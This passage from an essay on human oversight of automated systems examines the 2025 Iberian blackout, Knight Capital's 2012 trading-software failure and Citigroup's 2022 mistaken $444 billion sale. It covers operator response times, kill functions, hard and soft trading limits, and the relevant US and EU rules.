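| 12:33:19 | 79 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
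| 12:33:21 | 81 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | 84 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, disconnects |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power and left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage and tripped more plants. According to a chapter of the final report, reproduced in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the voltage in Spain was above 110 percent of its nominal value for 16 seconds. The European scale for classifying grid incidents counts a voltage violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds, so it excludes the overvoltage that blacked out Spain and Portugal.

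### The reactors that stayed off

At 12:32, about 58 percent of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was connected. The other 42 percent was available, including some that staff had disconnected during the oscillations a few minutes earlier. ENTSO-E attributes the failure to reconnect it to the processing time manual switching needs.

No reactor would connect until a person acted, so the manual switching was a gate in Baum and Laux's terms. Here the gate blocked the remedy, and nobody had to refuse to connect a reactor for that to happen.

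The operators had made more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning, by EPRI's count, and had switched one southern reactor six times in three hours. They were using the reactors to respond to a voltage that kept rising and falling. This works when the swings take minutes, but it can leave the reactors in the wrong position when a faster swing arrives.

### The time budget

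An operator can control a process only if

*detection + diagnosis + decision + switching < the time the process allows.*

The first large trip is a reasonable deadline, because the cascade became much harder to stop once plants were disconnecting. That leaves 57 seconds for all four steps.

Detecting the rise would have taken some of the available time. The voltage started below 420 kilovolts, and Bialek notes that the transmission voltage was still under Spain's 435-kilovolt limit when the first overvoltage trips occurred. An alarm set at that limit would have sounded after the deadline. An alarm at 420 kilovolts would have sounded earlier, but the voltage had been going above that level for much of the morning, so the alarm would not have stood out.

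Diagnosis is harder still, because for the first few seconds an operator would have had trouble telling the final voltage rise from earlier swings. On 22 April the voltage in the south-west had risen by around 20 kilovolts in less than two minutes, and no blackout followed. On the morning of the 28th it had moved by about 45 kilovolts in five minutes. Grid operators could not see some of the causes, because they could not monitor most rooftop solar systems. According to pv magazine's report on the panel's findings, staff also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the system required and what generators were supplying.

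Software might have helped, but probably not in time. Control rooms commonly use tools that simulate what would happen if a component failed, and these typically run every 5, 10 or 15 minutes. With a five-minute cycle, the chance that a new result arrives in any given 57-second period is about one in five. With a fifteen-minute cycle it is about one in sixteen. (No public report documents which tools Red Eléctrica's operators had or what they displayed.)

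Then someone had to decide which reactors to connect and connect them. Neither the panel's briefing nor EPRI's review includes a figure for how long switching takes, but there is indirect evidence. In one ten-minute period that day, operators disconnected 17 reactors, connected 5 lines and changed the voltage settings of direct-current links twice, an average of one action every 25 seconds. At that pace, if operators had detected the problem, diagnosed it and decided what to do within 30 seconds, which is very fast, they would have had time for one action before the transformer tripped and perhaps one more before the second trip, at 76 seconds.

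This is only a rough estimate. Several people may have been working in parallel, and a team that had already decided to connect every available reactor could have gone faster. But to finish in time, the operators would have had to do almost all their thinking before 12:32:00. Johnsen and Park's ten-minute estimate is more than ten times the 57 seconds available.

### The hours before

By the counterfactual test, a competent operator who judged that the voltage was rising uncontrollably could have changed the outcome earlier in the morning, but could have changed very little after 12:32:00.

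According to EPRI, overvoltage after the swings around 10:30 had already caused demand to disconnect, a sign that the grid had too little voltage control. Red Eléctrica might have responded by bringing back hydroelectric units, which control voltage and can help damp oscillations. They also start quickly, while gas plants take a long time. Many hydroelectric units had been running that morning and had shut down in response to market prices. EPRI found no public explanation of why Red Eléctrica did not bring them back.

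The operators knew that the south-west was short of voltage-controlling generation. They discussed the shortage in recorded calls with the local network operator and said the market's merit order, which ranks plants by price, was an obstacle to getting more. The recordings do not show whether they thought they were allowed to depart from it. If they did not, they lacked the authority to act well before they ran out of time.

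EPRI's review needs some caution because it was paid for by Iberdrola and Endesa, two power companies with a stake in the dispute over responsibility, and Endesa supplied the recordings. EPRI also worked from the panel's factual report of October 2025, before the final analysis was available. But the recordings aren't needed to conclude that any human control over those last seconds had to come from earlier decisions about how many generators to run, how much reactor capacity to hold back and which responses to make automatic.

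### Automatic defences for a different emergency

The automatic defences in Spain and Portugal worked as designed. The main one, load shedding, disconnects blocks of customers when the grid's frequency falls. Frequency falls when generation cannot keep up with demand, so cutting demand normally restores the balance.

On 28 April, excessive voltage caused the shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers further reduced the load on the lines and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power, which pushed the voltage higher. EPRI warns that load shedding can speed up a collapse in a grid with this problem. Load shedding is meant to make up for lost generation, but it can remove more by disconnecting solar panels on the same local lines as the customers.

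Transformers that adjust their own voltage ratio did not help either. They usually wait 10 to 60 seconds before the first adjustment, so that they do not respond to every small fluctuation. Protection devices at some plants acted too early. The panel found that some were set to trip at voltages below the required thresholds, and some tripped instantly where a short delay would have let a spike pass.

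Automatic devices carried out most of the collapse, each protecting its own equipment or responding to its own measurement, so the blackout does not show that the machines would have coped without human intervention. According to the panel's simulations, more inertia, the stabilising effect of heavy rotating generators, would not have saved the connection to Europe. More reactive-power margin could have prevented the cascade.

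### Removing the manual step

The panel recommends automatic control of shunt reactors, in which local controllers connect a reactor when the voltage is too high and disconnect it when the voltage is too low. These controllers are far simpler than the machine-learning ones that now run some industrial plants, and they are not new. The French grid operator has automated about half of its comparable equipment. When a fault lasted seven seconds in Sweden in 2022, 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession, and EPRI credits this switching with helping to prevent a collapse.

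The operator adds so little to this step that the case for removing them from it is strong. When the voltage is too high and still climbing, connecting a reactor is nearly always right, and it is easy to reverse. A mistaken connection does much less harm than a late one. The same argument would be weak for automating the restart of a pipeline, where a wrong action can do great damage and there is plenty of time to check.

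But automation has its own risks, because badly coordinated controllers can overshoot or repeatedly switch reactors on and off in reaction to one another. Reactors are also too coarse to control voltage on their own. Red Eléctrica (2025) maintains that its reactors operated correctly but, as static devices, could not make up for missing dynamic control by generators. EPRI also calls manual switching ineffective against fast-changing conditions, although its sponsors are on the other side of the dispute. The panel therefore wants wind and solar plants to respond to voltage wherever possible, instead of keeping to a fixed ratio.

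People would still have to choose the settings. A controller that connects reactors only at 435 kilovolts is useless if plants start disconnecting at or below that level. This is one reason the panel wants Spain to apply the European limit of 420 kilovolts, which would leave some room between the voltage at which reactors connect and the voltage at which plants disconnect. The panel also asks grid operators to check plants' protection settings and to investigate unexpected trips on ordinary days, when a wrong setting does little harm.

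People are also responsible for maintaining reserves, because a controller can't connect a reactor that is already in use or hundreds of kilometres from the problem. The panel asks operators to keep enough static and dynamic reserves for rapid voltage changes and to make them visible in real time, with suitable alarm settings. An operator who sees the reserve shrinking over an hour has time to start another generator, which is a much better use of a person than asking them to respond within 57 seconds.

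The panel also recommends regular joint drills in which grid operators and power producers test their defence plans and response times. Drills matter more once the switching is automatic because staff will get less practice with it, a problem Bainbridge described. But the quality of the simulators limits how useful drills can be, and EPRI warns that existing simulators cannot reproduce the complex behaviour of grids with many inverter-connected plants. It suggests running such grids with larger margins until training and tools improve.

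### Responsibility, and what Spain has changed

Red Eléctrica blamed the generators in its June 2025 report. It concluded that some plants had disconnected incorrectly and others had broken the voltage-control rules, and that it had planned the day on the assumption that everyone would comply. The review for Iberdrola and Endesa instead emphasizes the small number of generators scheduled and Red Eléctrica's own switching.

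The panel's findings support parts of both accounts. Several large conventional generators delivered the required reactive power less than 75 percent of the time, but the rules did not specify how quickly they had to respond and set no penalty for falling short. The panel does not assign liability. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists one panel member from Red Eléctrica and three from the Spanish regulator, the CNMC, although experts from unaffected grid operators led the panel. After the report was published, Red Eléctrica said it "did not fail", according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). In April 2026 the CNMC opened proceedings against both sides, alleging "very serious" infringements by Red Eléctrica and "serious" ones by power companies.

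Spain first responded by running more gas-fired generation, which provides dynamic voltage control, and limiting the share of renewables. This did not solve the problem. In October 2025 Red Eléctrica warned the CNMC of abrupt voltage variations over the previous two weeks that could disconnect generation or demand, according to Brussels Signal's *Spain at urgent risk of new blackout, grid operator warns* (2025). Red Eléctrica asked for urgent temporary changes to the operating rules.

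Since then, Red Eléctrica has begun authorising renewable plants to control voltage. Endesa notes that in many cases this needs no new investment, because the plants' inverters already have the function and it only needs to be activated. The change addresses one of the main causes of the blackout, since a plant in this mode can absorb more reactive power as the voltage rises, without waiting for an instruction. Red Eléctrica also says it has implemented or is implementing many of the panel's recommendations, which are voluntary. It is less clear how far this includes automatic reactor switching.

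## Knight Capital in 2012: staff who could not stop their own trading system

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million because its order-sending software bought and sold shares that no customer had asked for. Senior staff saw the positions building up when the market opened, yet the firm took about 45 minutes to stop the software. Knight's staff had much longer to respond than Spain's grid operators, who had about a minute, but the firm had not worked out in advance when or how to disconnect the system.

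The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them, but they describe the software and the firm's procedures in detail.

### One server out of eight

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router, called SMARS, took a customer's order (the "parent") and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues until the customer had all the shares. A router like this has to count the shares bought so that, if a customer wants 1,000, it stops sending orders once it has bought 1,000.

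Power Peg, an old function in Knight's order router, SMARS, had once counted the shares filled on each order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counting step earlier in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer tell when an order was complete. The defect did no harm for seven years because nothing activated Power Peg.

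Then the New York Stock Exchange announced a new programme for retail orders, starting on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg but reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker that had once switched it on. Servers with the new code sent orders marked "yes" to the new programme, while any server with the old code still started Power Peg when it received one.

Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed because Knight did not require a second person to check the work. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the events that followed.

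When trading began, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth sent child orders continuously, however many shares it had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but the router never received this information. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares, an average of almost 19,000 executions per customer order and about 1,500 per second.

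The average execution was only about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would probably have let nearly all the orders through. Knight did have an automatic price limit, but it did not cover orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, which included these 212.

By the time the router stopped, Knight had net purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own. The loss averaged about $10 million for every minute the router ran, though the total also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed the positions.

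### From the first email to the failed repair

The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began sending automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them to diagnose the fault afterwards.

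The emails were less clear than they seem in hindsight. Someone who did not know the router's history could have taken "Power Peg disabled" as good news, since Knight had meant to get rid of Power Peg. To see the problem, a reader would have had to ask why a function the firm had abandoned nine years earlier was producing errors. There was time to ask, and the SEC describes the messages as a potential opportunity to fix the fault before it did any damage.

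When the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of positions accumulating in the 33 Account, an internal account that temporarily held trades Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

The firm's main risk-monitoring tool, PMON, displayed positions after the trades had happened. It gave no automatic alerts and did not show the limits, so the person watching had to know them. In heavy trading it also fell behind and showed inaccurate figures. Above all, PMON was not connected to the order entry system, so exceeding a limit did not stop further orders. The 33 Account had a limit of $2 million. At the morning's average pace, the unwanted positions would have passed that limit in about a second, and they eventually grew to more than 3,000 times the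 limit.

Knight relied mainly on its technology team, which searched for the cause while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The SEC does not record why, but the team probably suspected the newly installed software because the trouble had started on its first day of use, and going back to the previous version is a standard remedy.

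In this case, the previous version was the problem. New customer orders still carried the flag, and without the new code, the flag started Power Peg on those seven servers too. The SEC found that this made the problem worse. If the servers shared the flagged orders equally, the fault now affected eight times as many orders. The SEC's order does not give the time of the attempted repair or explain how Knight finally stopped the router, so it is impossible to calculate how much of the loss the repair caused.

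Enbridge's staff had also acted on a plausible explanation and made the problem worse, in their case by pumping more oil. But they thought the pipeline was intact, whereas Knight's staff knew that something was badly wrong. Automation bias may help explain why nobody investigated the emails, but it does not explain why staff spent 45 minutes trying to repair a system that they should first have disconnected.

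### Which conditions held

The staff had forty-five minutes, more than four times Johnsen and Park's estimate for handling an industrial crisis. That was ample time to disconnect a router, but too little to trace a fault to a change made in 2005 while the losses mounted.

Senior people were watching, and nothing in the SEC's findings suggests that anyone had to wait for permission to act, so the staff had authority in that sense. But Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. An engineer who disconnected the router would have been deciding on their own to shut off a system that handled at least one percent of US share trading. People are likely to hesitate to do that if nobody has told them the decision is theirs.

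Knight's staff had poor information. They did not recognise a clue in the emails, and the monitoring tool showed that positions were growing but not why. Their competence is harder to assess, because the engineers may have known the router well and still had no reason to remember Power Peg. Knight also had no supervisory procedures for responding to incidents, so the engineers had no agreed response to practise.

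Knight's staff eventually stopped the orders, but the firm had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally. The firm had the necessary know-how, since one trading group already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies, which took effect when a strategy exceeded its profit-and-loss limits.

By the counterfactual test, Knight's staff had partial control, because they could change the outcome and eventually did. If they had been able to disconnect the router five minutes after the opening, Knight would have lost about $50 million at the average rate of loss.

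### What the US rule requires

The SEC had adopted a rule to prevent this kind of accident in November 2010, and firms had to comply from July 2011. The market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), applies to brokers that trade directly on exchanges or give others access to them. Their systems must reject orders that would take a customer or the firm itself over a preset credit or capital limit, that exceed price or size limits, or that appear to be duplicates.

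Under the rule, people do the slower work of setting the limits and reviewing the controls at least once a year. The chief executive certifies every year that the controls comply. Surveillance staff must receive trade reports immediately after execution, but nobody has to approve individual orders. The rule does not mention a kill function.

This division of labour is sensible because no person could have checked 1,500 trades a second. At Knight, however, the slow human tasks failed first. In its initial assessment, the firm mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 a trading desk accidentally generated live prices from leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

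In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls themselves complied. The SEC treats this as an unintentional drafting error that he did not notice. He could have refused to sign, so his approval was more than a formality. But the reviews behind the certificate had never considered a router failure, and correct wording would not have changed that.

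Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than three percent of the accident's cost.

### European rules on monitoring and kill functions

European law gives people a larger role during trading. The main text is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which covers investment firms that trade using algorithms.

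| | What software must do | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | Reject orders that exceed credit, capital, price or size limits, or that look like duplicates | Set the limits, review the controls every year and certify that they comply |
| EU algorithmic-trading rules | Block orders that exceed limits, raise alerts in real time and cancel unexecuted orders on command | Authorise algorithms, review material changes, monitor trading live and decide when to use the kill function |

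The European regulation requires a person designated by senior management to review any material change before it goes live, which addresses the missing double-check at Knight. Risk and compliance staff must have the skills to follow up on automatic alerts and enough authority to challenge the people running the algorithms. Compliance staff must also have access to the kill function or be in contact at all times with someone who does.

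The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, explains in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) who must monitor trading in real time. The trader in charge of the algorithm must do so, and so must a risk function that does not report to that trader. ESMA does not count the head of the trading desk as independent. It also does not think an IT department has the powers and tools to challenge a trader, which is a problem for any firm that would leave an incident to its technology team, as Knight did.

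The briefing also covers firms that claim to be outside the rules because a trader authorises each order. ESMA rejects this claim if a computer has determined the order's price, quantity or timing.

Hard blocks are mandatory and soft warnings are strongly recommended. ESMA adds that traders must not evade a hard block by splitting a large order into small ones. Dismissing a soft warning should take some effort, such as retyping the order details. In 2022, a Citigroup trader dismissed the warnings on a mistaken sale. For routers, ESMA expects software to compare the running total of child orders with the parent order to catch loops. That check would have caught Knight's fault almost at once. The briefing interprets a binding regulation but is not itself binding.

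### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

Recent inspections suggest that automatic limits are now common and that the weaker safeguard is the people responsible for them. For its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined ten firms that trade with their own money under rules derived from the EU regulation. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. At some firms, though, compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge them, or nobody had documented who was responsible for which control. Some also had outdated or unclear procedures for testing and deploying algorithms, which is where Knight's trouble began.

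*Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that the FCA required two of the ten firms to attest formally that they would make progress. The sample was small, and the review relied largely on the firms' own assessments, supplemented by data requests and meetings. The published findings do not mention kill functions, so they do not show whether staff could use one quickly.

FINRA, the industry body that supervises brokers in the United States, still finds faults in their controls. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes some firms that set limits at unreasonable levels or relied on a vendor's controls without understanding them. Others looked at separate control systems without considering their combined effect. The report does not state how many firms had each fault.

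FINRA found that some firms had no adequate procedure for approving an increase to a limit during the trading day, recording the reason or restoring the old limit afterwards. This can undo the benefit of a hard block. If a trader can get the limit raised with a quick phone call, the block works more like a soft warning, and whoever answers the phone makes the decision. FINRA recommends that firms document such increases. When staff release an order that has triggered a soft block, it wants them to write down why and a supervisor to review the reasons separately.

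### The decision to stop

A kill function would have helped Knight only if it had stopped the router itself. The European regulation defines the function as the ability to cancel unexecuted orders immediately, but a program that is still running can send thousands more, and cancellation does not reverse completed trades. The regulation separately requires firms to test that they can switch an algorithm off where necessary, which is the control Knight needed most.

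Even a complete stop would have left Knight with a large position. At the average pace of accumulation, it would have held about $150 million in unwanted long and short positions after one minute and about $740 million after five. It would then have had to trade out of them in markets that its own trading had disturbed. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading volume during the 45 minutes and the price moved by more than ten percent.

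Stopping a trading algorithm can also create risk. Suppose a firm has bought shares and its algorithm is about to sell futures to offset them. If someone stops the algorithm between the two trades, the firm is exposed to any fall in the market. A firm that supplies prices to other traders also makes trading harder for them when it suddenly withdraws. Whoever decides whether to stop the algorithm has to weigh these risks in seconds, often without knowing whether it is faulty or just trading heavily.

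ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows for this judgement. A firm does not need one button for all its systems, and it can stop them in stages to avoid disrupting the market. But a single decision must be enough to withdraw all its orders or any part of them immediately. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member is technically unable to do so, or if the order book contains erroneous duplicates.

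The decision to disconnect the router should have been easy, because the positions were unintended and growing every minute. Disconnecting it would have interrupted service to customers, but the team could have reconnected it once they understood the fault. They would also have had time to decide how to sell the positions. A firm can make this decision easier by agreeing in advance that staff will disconnect the system before diagnosing the fault whenever positions pass a certain size without explanation. This resembles Enbridge's ten-minute rule and has the same weakness, since someone may always offer an explanation. A hard block on the firm's total position avoids this problem, provided that nobody raises the limit to keep trading.

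Regulators require more thorough testing of the software than of the people overseeing it. Under the European regulation, firms must check every year that their controls, including the kill function, can handle twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. The prescribed stress tests do not measure how long the person in charge takes to decide to use the kill function.

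## Citigroup's mistaken sale of 2022: a trader who dismissed the warnings

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The order system displayed 711 messages about limits the order had exceeded, and the trader dismissed every warning that the system allowed a trader to dismiss. The trader noticed the mistake and stopped the selling about 14 minutes after it began. Unlike Knight Capital's software, which had sent orders that nobody wanted, Citigroup's software carried out the instruction it received, and the failure was in the checks between that instruction and the market.

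Two British regulators investigated Citigroup Global Markets Limited. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the order from screen to screen, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) adds a history of the firm's earlier trading incidents and internal audits. Citigroup settled with both regulators and did not dispute the FCA's findings.

### The wrong box

That morning a client wanted to sell futures on the MSCI World Index, which tracks shares worldwide. The deal would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in share prices, so the trader set out to sell some of the underlying shares as a hedge, starting with $58 million of European ones. A spreadsheet tool that could have worked out how much of each share to sell was unavailable, so at 8:54 a.m. the trader entered the order directly into the order system.

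The screen had one field for the order's value in dollars and another for the number of index units, and either could set its size. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of 349 stock orders in 13 countries with a total value of $444 billion.

The trader checked the result in a field that normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index price. But the price feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price, and the field showed the trader's own entry with a minus sign, −58,000,000. This looked like the expected number, and the trader clicked "Execute". Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them. It would have been safer to leave the field empty when the price was unavailable.

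### One alert with 711 messages

At 8:56 a pop-up headed "Trade Limit Warning" listed the 711 messages. It showed 18 at a time, so reading them all would have meant scrolling through 40 screens. The Prudential Regulation Authority counted 65 messages about hard blocks and classed the rest as soft warnings. The trader could select "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose to override without scrolling through the list.

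| Limit on | Type | Threshold | Effect on 2 May |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Value of one stock order | Hard | $2 billion | Together with the limit on shares, cancelled 58 orders |
| Shares in one stock order | Hard | 200 million | Together with the limit on value, cancelled 58 orders |
| Value of one stock order | Soft | $50 million | None after the override |
| One stock order as a share of average daily trading | Soft | 30% | None after the override |
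| Value of the whole basket | Soft | $100 million | None after the override |
| Value of the whole basket | Hard | No limit in London | None |

The two hard blocks, which the trader could not override, stopped $248 billion of orders. The trader dismissed 646 soft warnings with a single click. But the hard blocks checked each stock separately, and the limit for a single stock was 34 times the intended value of the whole basket, so they let through 291 orders worth $196 billion.

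The soft warning about the basket's total value should have been the most useful one for exposing the mistake, but it was at the very bottom of the list. It also depended on price data from the same broken feed that had disabled the field the trader checked, so it read only that the total "cannot be found".

Putting both kinds of message in one list made each less effective. Hard-block messages described orders the system had already stopped, whereas soft warnings required a decision from the trader. The hard-block messages were the best evidence that the entire basket was wrong, because no single stock in a $58 million basket can be worth $2 billion. A short alert containing only those messages would have been difficult to misread. The system treated each one as a problem with a single stock, cancelled that order and offered to send the others. The trader could dismiss all the soft warnings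 with one button, however serious they were. A trader might also have assumed that the system had already blocked anything dangerous, although neither regulator reports what this trader was thinking.

Traders on the desk had reason to take the pop-up lightly. In November 2020 another order triggered a warning about price limits, and the trader closed it and carried on. That warning was correct, since a software change had mistakenly applied clients' price limits to the firm's own trades, and Citigroup made a small loss. The trader said the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Enbridge's staff had similarly learned to discount leak alarms.

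Citigroup could have found out how often traders dismissed these warnings. In August 2020 its internal auditors reported that nobody in the European business was monitoring whether overrides in this order system were appropriate. The auditors warned that mistaken orders might reach the market and disrupt it.

### Where the $444 billion went

After the override, a "Final Trade Confirmation" box showed that 291 orders remained, worth about $196 billion in total. The trader clicked "OK", which sent the orders to the firm's electronic trading system.

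| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---:|---:|
| The trader enters the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Two hard blocks cancel the largest orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejects some of the rest | 7 | $7 billion |
| The selling algorithm receives the remainder | 284 | $189 billion |

In its public summary, the FCA says Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion, but its notice attributes $248 billion of that to the two hard blocks. The other $7 billion comes from seven rejections by the trading system, which were due to missing data or market holidays rather than the size of the orders.

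The trader had selected an algorithm that spreads sales over the day in line with the usual trading volume, to get close to the day's average price. It sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes, which was 24 times the intended sale but less than one percent of the total sent to the algorithm. The trader had time to notice the mistake mainly because the algorithm was designed to sell slowly.

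Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4 percent below its previous close within five minutes. The drop was brief, and the FCA says only that it "coincided" with the sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

While the algorithm was running, four automatic controls suspended 242 of the orders, worth $163 billion. One of them suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved more than a set percentage since the order arrived. Staff had raised this threshold from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years. On 2 May, this control suspended only eight orders.

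### Why London had no limit on the whole basket

Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013. The block, set at $4 billion by the time of the mistake, would have cancelled the entire order. Citigroup never added it to the European version of the order system, and neither regulator explains why.

The omission fits a wider pattern in which the firm's controls varied by office and by the route an order took. Another hard block, which rejected any order larger than 95 percent of a stock's average daily trading, would also have stopped the whole basket, but it covered orders sent directly to exchanges and not those sent through the trading algorithms. Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them, so it missed a chance to find such gaps. In 2018, internal auditors had already blamed weaknesses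 in this business partly on relying too much on controls that only partly reduced a risk.

Lower limits on individual stocks would not have been enough. Three days after the mistake, Citigroup cut its limit for one stock from $2 billion to $250 million. If that limit had applied on the day, the 291 orders that got through could still have totaled as much as $73 billion. The firm added the $4 billion basket limit on 13 May, 11 days after the mistake, closing a gap that had existed for nine years.

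The new hard limit of $4 billion would not block a mistaken basket of $1.4 billion, the amount the algorithm sold. Citigroup could set the limit lower, but it would then block some genuine large orders from clients. The trader's judgement is still the main check on the total value of baskets between $100 million, where the soft warning appears, and $4 billion.

Hard blocks can also fail without anyone noticing. In January 2021 Citigroup's technology staff switched off some checks in its order router that duplicated earlier ones, and a software bug disabled several others at the same time. In May the router began sending about 600 orders a second for a single client order. The exchange spotted the problem, and the router had generated more than a million orders by the time staff cancelled them. In another part of the firm, traders changed a size limit about 985 times in 14 months without the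 approval Citigroup's policy required. Only 31 of those changes raised the limit, but a limit that traders can raise without approval is closer to a soft warning than a hard block.

### The people watching the screens

The team that normally monitored the firm's own algorithmic orders was understaffed, with one post vacant for a year. On the day of the mistake, it handed over monitoring at 8:48, because of planned leave, to a desk that mainly handled clients' orders.

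Eight minutes later, the monitoring screen received 284 alerts in six seconds, one for each order above $25 million. This was an alarm flood by any industrial standard, but it was easier to interpret than the one at Milford Haven. The screen linked every alert to one desk and one trader, so reading a few would have been enough to identify the source. The covering desk did not pass the alerts on. When the market fell, its staff answered clients' questions, phoned other trading desks and searched the newswires for a cause. After the trader had cancelled Citigroup's order, a senior manager told them that it had caused the fall.

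A second team watched for signs of disorderly markets. Its software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, which hid most of the order's value. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The Prudential Regulation Authority believes that the trader could have cancelled the order immediately if someone had passed on the first alerts. The covering desk had the information and almost 14 minutes to phone the trader, but it did not ordinarily monitor these orders and did not connect the falling market with the alerts on its own system.

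### A human error that a machine should have caught?

Citigroup said that the matter "arose from an individual error that was identified and corrected within minutes", according to Benzinga's *UK regulators hit Citi with a massive $79M fine*. If that account is complete, the case has little to do with human oversight, because a person made a typing mistake and the machine was supposed to check it.

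This is right about the remedy. Comparing an order's value with a fixed limit takes no judgement, and software does it faster and more reliably than people, so asking traders to concentrate harder would be a poor substitute. Both regulators call a hard block on the basket's value the primary preventive control for this kind of mistake.

The trader was also the reviewer. Once the system had flagged the order, Citigroup left the decision to send it with the person who had just made the mistake. The trader had the authority and the means to refuse, since choosing "Cancel all" at 8:56 would have stopped the order. The Bank of England describes the trader as experienced. By the counterfactual test, then, the trader was in control rather than a nominal approver. The weak point was the information, which was available but badly presented.

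The trader also caught the mistake, which neither monitoring team managed to do. At 9:07 the trader opened a separate risk system to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. It should have shown a Citigroup position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if prices rose. Instead it showed an $800 million position that would gain if prices fell, concentrated in European shares and growing quickly. The trader went back to the order system, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30. At the average pace, the algorithm sold about $350 million of shares in those three and a half minutes, so a kill function that worked at the first attempt might have reduced the damage.

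### Confirming an order and checking it

The trader clicked through three prompts, "Execute", "Override soft warnings" and "OK". The last one accurately displayed the order's total, which was more than 3,000 times the intended amount, but the trader still did not notice it.

The risk system worked better because it calculated the position from actual trades, so the error in the price field did not affect it, and because the trader opened it with a particular figure in mind. A confirmation box needs only a yes or no, so someone who has already decided to go ahead can answer without reading it. People who approve the actions of software agents all day can develop the same habit. It was partly luck that the trader looked at the risk system when they did, because they were checking a colleague's work and not their own.

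A better confirmation step would ask the trader to type the order's expected value in dollars, then compare it with the system's figure. Here the trader would presumably have typed 58 million, while the system would have calculated $196 billion. ESMA's suggestion that traders retype the order details would help only if those details included the value, since a trader who retyped the quantity would repeat the mistake. Firms would also have to reserve this step for unusual orders, because traders who had to do it many times a day would probably start copying the figure from the screen.

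### The fines and later reviews

In May 2024 the FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30 percent discount for settling. The FCA based its fine on the revenue of the desks that used the order system since May 2013, when New York got its basket limit. The Prudential Regulation Authority also considered that it had repeatedly told Citigroup to improve its trading controls. Zawya's *Citigroup fined $14mln in Germany for regulatory lapses* puts the British fines at about $78 million and a related German one at about $14 million. Together the fines were almost twice the trading loss, whereas Knight's penalty was a small fraction of the cost of its accident.

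The crash also led European regulators to examine firms' controls on orders before they reach the market, as ESMA (2024) announced. They found that most firms had such controls but implemented and governed them in different ways, not always robustly, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025). This work led to ESMA's briefing of February 2026. As the law firm CMS notes in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, firms should collect statistics on how often their limits are triggered and use them to judge whether the limits work. If a firm also recorded what traders did next, it could identify the warnings they nearly always dismiss and adjust the thresholds or drop those warnings.

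The FCA's 2025 review of ten trading firms is less relevant to alerts like Citigroup's. Many of those firms checked orders on an internal server that blocked any order exceeding a limit. But their orders came from algorithms, while Citigroup's trader was entering a hedge for a client's deal by hand. The published findings contain no mention of pop-ups or soft warnings, so they cannot be used to estimate how often traders at those firms click through them.

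## The SCHUFA judgment: when a credit score already is the decision

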